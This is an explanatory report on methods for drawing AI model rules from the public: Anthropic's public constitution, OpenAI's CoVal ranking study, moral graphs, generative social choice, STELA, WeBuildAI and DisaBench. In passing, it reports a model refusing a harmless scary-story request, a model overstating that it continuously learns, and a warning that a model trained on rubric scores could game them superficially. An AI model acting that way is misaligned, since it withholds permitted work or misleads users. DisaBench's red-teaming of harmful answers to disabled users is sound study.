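To check that their training had worked roughly as expected, the team also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic had released. MMLU tests knowledge and language understanding, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
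| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public and standard models were nearly equal in language and mathematics. For the last two rows, paid raters in the United States talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. They made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores convert these choices into points. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means raters would prefer the standard model about 53 per cent of the time.

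The October 2023 post reported no significant differences in either score. The later paper calls the harmlessness gap "only just statistically significant", but its abstract and conclusion still describe the models as equivalent. That description is fair for such a small gap, though the gap favours Anthropic's constitution.

The main difference was in social bias. The team used BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. A typical question might mention an old person and a young one and ask which is forgetful. The public model showed less bias than the standard model on all nine social dimensions, including age, disability and physical appearance, though the post describes the difference as clear but small. It also showed less bias than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of the nine.

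On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of real Americans, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the standard model to every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The lower similarity is less surprising given that the national sample whose rules were used to train the public model had asked for an impartial assistant rather than one that shares their views.

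The team also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model answered that it had no view on controversial claims. The public model also answered that dogfights should be banned, while the standard model refused to discuss the subject. These answers fit the public's preference for facts, but the team chose the prompts knowing what was in both constitutions, so the answers illustrate possible differences but don't show how common those differences are.

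Following a principle did not always make an answer better. The public constitution favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the team asked the models whether they could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously improving. The standard model's answer, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with experience, was closer to the truth.

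### Did the public's principles reduce the bias?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain why bias fell especially sharply for disability. The experiment cannot confirm this because the team did not train a third model without the principle on disability to see whether the improvement disappeared.

Bias also fell especially sharply for physical appearance, which no public principle mentions. A model can score better on BBQ by saying that it cannot tell, and the public model was more inclined to withhold judgment on subjective matters. Its principles on impartiality could therefore have lowered its bias scores across all nine dimensions. The constitution would then still have caused the improvement, but through different principles from the one the team singled out.

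The two constitutions also differ in ways that have little to do with who wrote them. Anthropic's is repetitive and uses the word "harmless" six times. The public constitution is longer and more positively worded, and the team removed repetition from it. Part of the effect could come from this editing, and Anthropic might have achieved that part by editing its own constitution.

The results also come from a single pair of models. The team used the same random seeds for both, which removes one source of accidental difference, but only repeated training runs could show how much the bias scores vary by chance. The nine improvements out of nine are not independent results, because they all come from the same two models.

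Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tests directly measured whether the public model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Konya et al. (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, came closer to measuring this for prompts about mental health. They collected objectives that about 96 per cent of the US public supported and asked experts to write rules for achieving them. An automated grader using those rules scored answers much as human experts did (correlation 0.84). Developers can use this kind of test to check whether a model's answers meet goals the public supports, but not to identify which part of its training is responsible.

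### What the organisers claimed

In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues wrote that the method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". There is strong evidence of transparency, since they published both constitutions, the votes, the code and a long list of their own judgment calls, including those they regretted. The evidence of accountability is weaker. The team told participants that it would use the rules to direct its chatbot's behaviour, but the paper describes no stage at which participants could check how staff had merged or reworded their statements. CIP called the experiment a success but said it was more excited about the process than about the model.

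The paper is more cautious than the memo. It calls the work "highly imperfect" and avoids claiming that the participants represent the will of the US public. In reply to the concern about staff influence, it says the team minimised its own judgment by using a numerical score, having several people work independently and changing the wording as little as possible. These steps limit any one person's influence but do not affect the choices the team made jointly, such as the screening questions and the cut-off.

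Participants could vote on statements in Polis and add their own, but they could not reply to one another, and nobody had to hear an argument against a rule before supporting it. Anthropic's post nonetheless describes the exercise as "online deliberation". The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have asked whether Polis is meant to survey a population or to develop consensus. Anthropic's exercise was closer to a survey, though participants wrote most of the statements they voted on.

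Huang and colleagues agree that discussion could have produced more considered views. They also regret not showing participants examples of how a model behaves, which would have helped people connect an abstract rule with its effects. One public principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the team asked the public model for a very scary story about death, it apologised and declined, while the standard model began a story about a girl home alone at night. People who voted against a scary AI may have been thinking of threats or manipulation, and seeing those two answers would have let them say whether they also wanted the model to refuse scary stories.

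## What other ways are there to collect and combine people's views?

Researchers have tried three alternatives to having people vote on abstract rules. They have asked people to rank a chatbot's possible answers, interviewed them about the values behind their opinions, and condensed their written views into a few statements meant to represent the whole group. OpenAI ran or funded the main trial of each method. All three use language models for work that moderators or analysts would do in a forum, so the results partly depend on how accurately those models interpret people's views.

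### Ranking model answers

Ranking asks people to compare examples of a model's answers, then uses their rankings to work out the rules. Anthropic's participants never saw such examples. OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, then published its collective alignment study in August 2025. The study's participants had to read English but could write in their native language, and about a third lived in the United States.

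For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They started from realistic situations covering parts of the Model Spec that leave room for judgment, such as showing empathy or declining to write erotica. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A language model listed different views of the ideal answer and wrote answers to fit them. OpenAI's first account describes three such answers plus an ordinary one from GPT-4o, whereas the later account describes four chosen at random from a larger set.

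Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked the four answers to each prompt and explained their choice. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 for something the model should avoid to +10 for something it should do. They could also write and rate their own criteria.

This gives researchers both a preference and a reason for it, but only about the situations they chose to include. A participant who cared most about a subject missing from the prompts had no way to raise it.

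### Comparing the rankings with the Model Spec

OpenAI tested whether participants agreed with the Model Spec without asking them to read it. The team gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same four answers by the document's principles. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time.

If that figure counts pairs of answers, as the team's later analysis does, guessing would score 50 per cent. A score of 80 per cent would mean that the ranker and a typical participant put about five of a prompt's six pairs in the same order. Agreement was especially high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

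The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might read it differently, since a principle such as fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum can support several rankings. The company had also trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributes.

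OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if many more people took part.

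OpenAI adopted some of the proposals without asking participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant. The company acknowledges that its interpretation may be wrong and that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough.

### What the released data added

OpenAI released the participants' responses for other researchers to use. Hitzig and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original study, used the responses to test whether people's criteria predict which answers they prefer. After removing unusable entries, they had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. About 17 people on average worked on each prompt, too few to show how countries differ on any single prompt.

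The team scored an answer by adding up the criteria it met. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

**weight = average rating × ⁴√(number of raters)**

A criterion that 16 people rated at 4.5 on average has a weight of 9, which is 4.5 times 2, the fourth root of 16. Participants did not see one another's criteria, so each added criterion was rated only by the person who added it. If that person gave it the maximum rating of 10, its weight was 10, higher than that of the criterion 16 people rated. Hitzig and colleagues do not claim that their formula is the best, and they invite others to try different ones.

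Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the data, with no more than four compatible criteria per prompt. This made the criteria easier to apply but hid disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The short list leaves out both requests but includes an instruction to mention gender equality. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

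For the test, 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking. So the criteria capture some of what people want, but they predict a group's combined ranking much better than one person's choice.

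When the team scored five versions of GPT-5 on the short lists, the models typically met about two of the four criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating such a score as a measure of quality. A model trained to raise the score could learn to write long answers that meet each criterion only superficially, and some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

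### The Democratic Inputs grants

OpenAI supported more ambitious methods two years before its ranking study. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from OpenAI's non-profit arm for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI later reported that the teams struggled to recruit people across the digital divide, to produce a coherent result from diverse views, and to make their processes open enough for the public to trust.

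According to Rappler, the Collective Dialogues team found that people saw a process as more legitimate when it combined AI with other steps, such as a final vote. The grants also funded the moral graph and generative social choice, which handle disagreement very differently.

### Interviewing people about their values

A moral graph maps values, with an arrow from one value to another when participants consider the second wiser in a particular situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* because they thought voting on rules produced agreement on vague or arbitrary comments. Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of the project.

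Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it matters to the person beyond finding a table.

The method has four steps:

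1. A participant picks a difficult prompt. The trial offered three: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and a question about the weapons used by the 6 January rioters at the US Capitol.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant thinks an AI should consider in its answer. If the reply is a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks what good the slogan protects, or what the participant paid attention to in a similar choice in their own life.
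3. The chatbot writes a "values card", a title with a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit it until satisfied.
4. The participant reads three short stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. They judge whether that person became wiser.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because the wiser value clarifies what really mattered in the other or balances the other against further concerns. If most of the people who judge a story agree that the new value is wiser, the graph gains an arrow.

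For each context, Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. A value passes most of its score along its arrows, so support from a highly ranked value counts for more. Suppose participants judge "listen calmly" to be wiser than three other values, and "help her find her own words" to be wiser than "listen calmly". In a simple version of PageRank, each value starts with 1 point and receives 85 per cent of the score of every value that points to it:

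| Value | Arrows received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three other values | 0 | 1 |
| Listen calmly | 3 | 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 |
| Help her find her own words | 1 | 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02 |

Counting arrows would rank "listen calmly" first. PageRank instead ranks "help her find her own words" first, because people judged it wiser than "listen calmly", which had already beaten the other values. This ranking assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more testing.

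### What the moral graph trial found

The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Each participant judged three stories, so there were at most 1,500 judgments. Even if every judgment had contributed to the final graph, each arrow would be based on only 15 people's answers on average. A single mistaken arrow could also change the winner, as the arrow to "help her find her own words" does in the example.

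About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the method. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought the placement was fair. The first result is less impressive than the second because people had edited their cards until they were satisfied.

The team also hoped to use the graph to identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts. For the abortion prompt, the team found 60 conversations in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of them. As the team added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. In the paper's abstract, the team says that such "expert" values often rise to the top, which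 is a strong claim to make from one value on one prompt.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the values they collected apply to new situations, because participants chose cards written for another prompt about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). But the same result may mean that the cards are too broad to give the specific guidance the method promises. If a card written about a child's homework seems just as suitable for a question about abortion, it may not guide either answer very much.

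A more basic objection is that the interview can remove the disagreement it was meant to resolve. On abortion, participants' values included encouraging the girl to make her own choice and helping her find people with more life experience, and a chatbot could do both. But someone who began with "Abortion is murder" may also believe that a chatbot should discourage abortion, and a card about finding a wise mentor leaves that out. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that the values behind slogans often do not conflict, and they found no link between how ideological participants' first messages were and how well those participants felt represented. They accept that some questions are really about power and have no balancing value, and for those they would use separate personalised models or a vote.

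GPT-4 also had a lot of influence. It conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, and the team told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging a case written to persuade them. The team says it doesn't know how much a convincing story can sway people, and suggests replacing the stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

The paper also does not train a model. It proposes identifying the context at each point in a conversation, finding the highest-ranked value for that context, and having people or another model rate answers by how well they follow that value. The context would change during a conversation, for example if a user who had asked for advice began to panic. But some values may suit a person better than a chatbot, because participants described what they would care about in giving advice, and a chatbot does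 not have a friend's or a therapist's relationship with the user.

### Choosing a few statements that represent everyone

Generative social choice produces several statements, each representing an equal share of the participants, so that disagreement stays visible. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues combined voting theory with a language model that can write new statements. Polis's group-aware consensus favours statements that every opinion group accepts, whereas generative social choice can include a statement that others reject if a large enough group supports it.

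Its fairness condition is called balanced justified representation. If k statements have to represent n people, each statement is assigned to n/k of them. The set is unfair if at least n/k people could all point to the same alternative statement and say that it reaches a level of agreement which none of their assigned statements reaches. In symbols, there must be no group S, statement α and level θ such that:

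**|S| ≥ n/k, and uᵢ(α) ≥ θ > uᵢ(ω(i)) for every person i in S**

Here uᵢ is how highly person i rates a statement, and ω(i) is the statement assigned to that person.

In this invented example, six people rate five statements about a chatbot's memory on a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the statements have to represent the group, so each of the three represents two people.

| | A: Ask before remembering | B: Let users delete memories | C: Never sell memories | D: Remember by default | E: Use memories to make suggestions |
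|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Hugo | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Jonas | 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Kemi | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Lars | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | 30 | 31 | 18 | 15 |

The three statements with the highest totals are A, B and C. But Kemi and Lars rate none of these above 2, and both rate D at 7. They are a third of the group and are entitled to one of the three statements, so the set A, B and C is unfair.

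Choosing A, D and E would be unfair to the others. Four people like A, but it can speak for only two of them, so at least two would be left with D or E, which they rate at 2 or less, and they would prefer C. Because each statement must speak for an equal number of people, a third of the group can't take two-thirds of the statements.

Fish and colleagues' procedure finds a fair set in rounds. Each statement has to satisfy two people, so the procedure selects the statement with the greatest second-highest rating. In the first round that is A, with a second-highest rating of 9. The procedure then sets aside the two people who like A most, Gita and Hugo, and repeats the search among the other four. It selects B for Ines and Jonas, and finally D for Kemi and Lars. In this case, all six people get their favourite statement.

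A real exercise has no fixed list of statements, so the procedure uses a language model to predict how a person would rate a statement and to write a statement that a group of a given size would like as much as possible. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model did both perfectly, the result would be fair compared with every statement anyone could write. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. The paper compares the procedure with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group and chooses among them by combining the members' rankings.

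No model does either task perfectly. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. If the model's predictions are off by at most β points and its statements fall short of the best possible by at most δ points, the guarantee loosens by 2β + δ points. If β and δ are both half a point, a group could be assigned statements up to 1.5 points worse than the guarantee normally allows. A group may also have to be larger than its proportional share before the guarantee protects it.

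A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that without some structure in people's opinions, a model that sees only an eighth of the participants at a time could need an impractically large number of attempts. Real opinions usually have structure, since people who agree on one question tend to agree on related ones. In that case, random samples of participants are enough. The sample size needed does not have to grow with the number of participants, but it can grow as fast as roughly the fourth power of the number of statements.

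### The trial on chatbot personalisation

Fish and colleagues tested the method in November 2023 by asking 100 US residents how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. Participants read background material, considered three examples and answered four questions in their own words. The procedure turned their answers into five statements, each giving a view of the most important rule for personalisation.

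Four of the five statements concerned privacy or the user's control over data, and the other required the chatbot to avoid false or misleading information. The four overlap because the method produces more statements for a common view. The team read the original answers and found that 72 of the 100 people had mentioned privacy, data security or user control.

A second sample of 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest total rating. The assigned statement captured the views of 75 per cent of people "perfectly" and another 18 per cent "mostly".

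These figures are high, partly because the subject was not very divisive. Before the main procedure, GPT-4 wrote six example statements without seeing anyone's answers. One called for users to have an opt-out, and 49 of the first 100 participants thought it captured their opinion perfectly. The method's five statements did better, but comparing them with zero exaggerates the difference. A stronger test would compare them with five statements that a model wrote without reading any answers.

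Of the seven people who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices, and three thought that the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. With five statements, the fairness condition protects only groups that make up at least a fifth of the participants. A set of statements could meet the condition and still omit a smaller group's serious objection.

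### Can a language model answer for people?

In the personalisation trial, GPT-4 predicted how the first 100 participants would rate the five statements meant to represent them, and the participants never rated those statements themselves. The method therefore already uses simulated respondents to some extent. Other researchers have predicted people's votes on questions such as how to allocate donated kidneys or food, but those votes were between fixed options.

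In a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tested such predictions on opinions about abortion. They gave GPT-4o a person's written answers and their ratings of four statements, and asked it to predict the rating of a fifth. The average error was 0.93 points on a scale of 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. It did nearly as well when the two ratings were of the same statement by different people, so its accuracy did not depend only on which statements were popular.

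That accuracy is good enough to help search through possible statements. However, the model worked from a long account of each person's views, so the result does not show that a model could replace a survey by predicting what, say, a 60-year-old woman in Ohio thinks. Fish and colleagues also warn that language models have documented biases against some groups and viewpoints. If a model underestimates how strongly a minority objects to something, it can make the same mistake for every simulated member, and adding more simulated people would not correct it.

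Even an accurate prediction does not give people a chance to change their minds or correct a misreading. People seem to care about this, as most participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues preferred taking part themselves to having an AI agent argue for them. Fish and colleagues seem to have chosen the right safeguard. They let the model predict ratings while it searched for statements, then asked a new sample of real people to judge the result.

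### Comparison with group discussion

The methods differ in how much participants have to do and in what a developer receives. The last row shows Meta's 2023 forum for comparison.

| Method | People | What each person did | Information they received | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | Judged 5 to 20 prompts | Four possible answers to each prompt | Rankings, reasons and criteria |
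| Moral graph | 500 | Talked to a chatbot and judged three stories, in about 15 minutes | Stories about other people's values | Values ranked by context |
| Generative social choice | 100, then 100 to check | Answered a written survey | Short background and three examples | Five statements |
| Group discussion (Meta) | 1,545 | Attended sessions of about three hours on each of two days | 50-page pack, other participants and experts | Support for each proposal, before and after |

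Computing costs were modest even in 2023. The moral graph used about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) per participant, which would cost a little over a dollar at the GPT-4 price Fish and colleagues quote. They spent about $500 on 8,000 predicted ratings for one experiment, and the expense limited how many tests they could run. A forum needs less computing, but someone has to write balanced materials, find experts and persuade people to give up a weekend. Fewer than one in ten of those interviewed for Meta's forum took part. A 15-minute task probably puts off fewer people, though those who sign up for online studies are also self-selected.

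Rankings are the easiest to use in training because developers already train models on comparisons between answers, though OpenAI used them to propose changes to a document instead. Values cards have to be matched to conversations first, and someone has to turn general statements or survey percentages into rules before a model can learn from them.

Group discussion does the most to inform people before they answer. In the moral graph trial, 70 per cent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, but they learned it from fictional stories and could not question anyone. OpenAI's participants did not see one another's criteria. OpenAI's report recommends that future studies give people more context and more time to deliberate. These changes would make ranking more like a forum and more expensive per person.

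## How are the views of particular communities brought in?

Researchers recruit members of particular communities separately and ask them to name harms, judge a system's answers or help design it. This has exposed faults that developers' rules and automated filters missed. But so far, communities have had real control only over small local tools, and much less over general models such as those behind ChatGPT.

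### Why a representative sample can miss the people most affected

A community that makes up 2 per cent of a country has about eight members in a representative sample of 400. If four of the eight support a proposal, true support in the community could be from about 16 to 84 per cent. The eight also barely affect the overall result. If 60 per cent of the other participants favour a rule and all eight oppose it, overall support is still 59 per cent. In a forum with discussion groups of ten, most of the eight would each be the only member of their community in their discussion group.

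Weighting cannot solve this, because it only brings the group back to 2 per cent of the total. Organisers can learn what the group thinks by recruiting extra members, since having about 100 of them reduces the margin of error to roughly 10 percentage points, but the group is still outvoted.

Representation by numbers counts everyone equally. This seems fair when a decision affects everyone about equally, but some rules for chatbots affect some people more than others. If a chatbot gives blind people dangerous cooking advice, for example, sighted people aren't harmed. Representation by stake gives more say to the people a decision affects most. But someone has to decide who has a stake, and the people chosen may not represent others who share it. This approach therefore seems better suited to finding harms than to settling conflicts between groups.

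### STELA: rules from under-represented communities

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked 44 Americans from four communities how a chatbot should behave. They wanted to know how these people's rules would differ from those developers write. A recruitment firm found 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians, all fluent in English. Women are about half of the population, so the team chose groups by their history of marginalisation rather than their size.

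To give participants something concrete to discuss, the team prepared example conversations with a chatbot. For each community, four specialists in online abuse listed typical themes, such as the idea that Latino people are in the country illegally. A language model then generated hundreds of conversations on each theme, writing both the hostile user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The researchers chose 6 to 10 borderline cases per session, because blatant insults would have upset participants and the team would have learned little from them.

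Each community had two 90-minute online sessions, with four to six people and a professional moderator. Participants rated the appropriateness of every chatbot reply before and after discussing it. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot replied that the engineer no longer counted as underprivileged after five years in industry. Participants objected that this was a hasty conclusion that could discourage someone from applying.

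Two researchers turned such comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different sessions, and outside experts checked the wording against participants' statements. The team compared the resulting 38 rules with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how each set divides among ten categories, with some rules counted in more than one.

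| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest about being an AI and its abilities | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Considerate | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Respects human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
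| Puts humanity's interests before its own | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Formal | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.1% |

The developers' rules concentrate on avoiding harm, while the participants cared more about balanced answers, sources, and a chatbot that doesn't guess who the user is. The developers' emphasis began fairly casually. *Desired behaviors* reports that Anthropic's researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria in 2021 partly because they were simple and memorable.

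It is less clear that these preferences come from being marginalised. Bergman and colleagues held no sessions with other Americans for comparison, and Anthropic's national sample also put more emphasis on impartiality than the company did. The choice of conversations probably mattered too, since people shown slanted answers about race and gender will tend to ask for impartial ones. The human rights category is absent partly because the team counted a rule against racial and religious prejudice as impartiality, even though its definition of human rights includes freedom from discrimination.

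Latina/o/x participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want chatbots to infer race from skin colour. When a chatbot explained the shortage of Black people in technology by their lack of computers and internet access, one participant called this explanation only partly correct, because it left out that states give Black schools worse services. A national vote on short statements could easily have missed these points. But the study had only 9 to 12 people per community, so it cannot show how many others share these views.

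Participants also had limited control. They did not propose the rules, and experts rather than participants checked the final wording. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully participatory nor fully deliberative. The study ended without training a model on their rules, so they leave open whether those rules would reduce harm better than the developers' rules.

### WeBuildAI: a food charity's algorithm

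People can have much more influence over a system that makes only one kind of decision. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that redistributes surplus food from shops and canteens. Its staff matched each donation by hand to an organisation such as a food pantry or shelter, and volunteers drove the food there. Staff often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might have meant longer drives, so the charity had to decide how much each goal mattered.

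The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of organisations that received food. Over a year, they helped to build an algorithm in five steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, poverty in the area and the date of an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software used these choices to work out how much each factor mattered to that person.
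3. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor.
4. They saw how well both models predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons and picked the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 who got this far chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. A Borda count then combined the rankings into one list.

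In the learned model, each recipient's score is a weighted sum:

**score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …**

Each x is the value of one factor, such as the area's poverty rate, and each β is the weight one participant gives that factor. The software estimates the weights that best explain that person's choices, allowing for some inconsistency.

The two ways of building a model could give different pictures of the same person's values. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her choices between recipients gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model based on her choices because it was closer to how the charity worked in practice. Another participant preferred his written rules, although they predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the model learned from his choices predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

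Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11, mainly because staff knew the whole operation. Weights like these can change who gets the food, as in this invented example where everyone within a group agrees:

| Group and share of votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
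|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | Shelter | Youth club | Pantry |
| Recipients, 24 | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |
| Volunteers, 19 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Donors, 11 | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |

The shelter gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111 points and the pantry gets (24 + 19 + 11) × 2 = 108, so the shelter wins even though three of the four groups put the pantry first. If the four groups had equal shares, the pantry would win easily. Only three of the charity's staff took part, so each of their votes counted about five times as much as a vote from a recipient organisation's employee.

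To evaluate the finished algorithm, *WeBuildAI* applied it to 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those staff had made. The Gini index, a measure of inequality, would be 0 if every organisation received the same number of donations and 100 if one received them all.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
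| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas, without longer drives. But choosing recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index further, to 32, so much of the gain in equality may have come from ending the staff's habit of choosing familiar organisations. Random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, so the participants' priorities probably explain why those areas received more donations. The researchers did not test an algorithm that a developer had designed alone with the same factors. At the time, the charity had not yet used the researchers' algorithm for real donations.

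The people who eat the food took no part, although the exercise was based on stake and they arguably had the most at stake. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how donations reached them. Employees of pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. The researchers planned to include the people who eat the food later. All but one of the participants were white.

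### Tests by disabled people and by teachers in Hawai'i

Communities can also influence a language model by deciding what counts as a failure. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers and disabled people built a test for harm to disabled users. More than 100 disabled people attended five one-hour online workshops, where they described failures they had met and ways to provoke them, such as asking a question as an employer instead of as a disabled person. Disabled contributors then defined 12 categories of harm with specialists in making models fail on purpose. The team dropped any category that the disabled contributors did not find meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

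The team wrote 175 prompts and put them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4. Four people, whose experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, did the initial judging, with two assessing each answer. In the final results, 23.6 per cent of the 525 answers were classed as harmful. Because 94 of the prompts were meant to provoke bad answers, this figure is not an estimate of everyday risk, but about one in seven answers to ordinary questions was also harmful. These included advice to a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done, and a full list of what could go wrong outside for someone who felt unsafe leaving home.

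These answers contain no abusive language, and automated filters missed nearly all of the harm. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1 per cent of the harmful answers, and a hate-speech classifier 2 per cent. Automated scoring can still find some problems when researchers design it for the purpose. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models with pairs of questions, only one of which mentioned a disability. Answers to the questions that mentioned a disability were more negative in tone, more stereotyped and more often wrong. It covered seven times as many models, but tone is a poor guide to whether a kind answer is patronising.

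People with disabilities did not always agree on that either. The two judges disagreed on 27 per cent of the answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.31 overall and only 0.09 for answers that might express pity. A fifth person settled the disputes. The method is supposed to rely on lived experience of disability, but Kim and colleagues say that this person had none and noticed fewer subtle harms.

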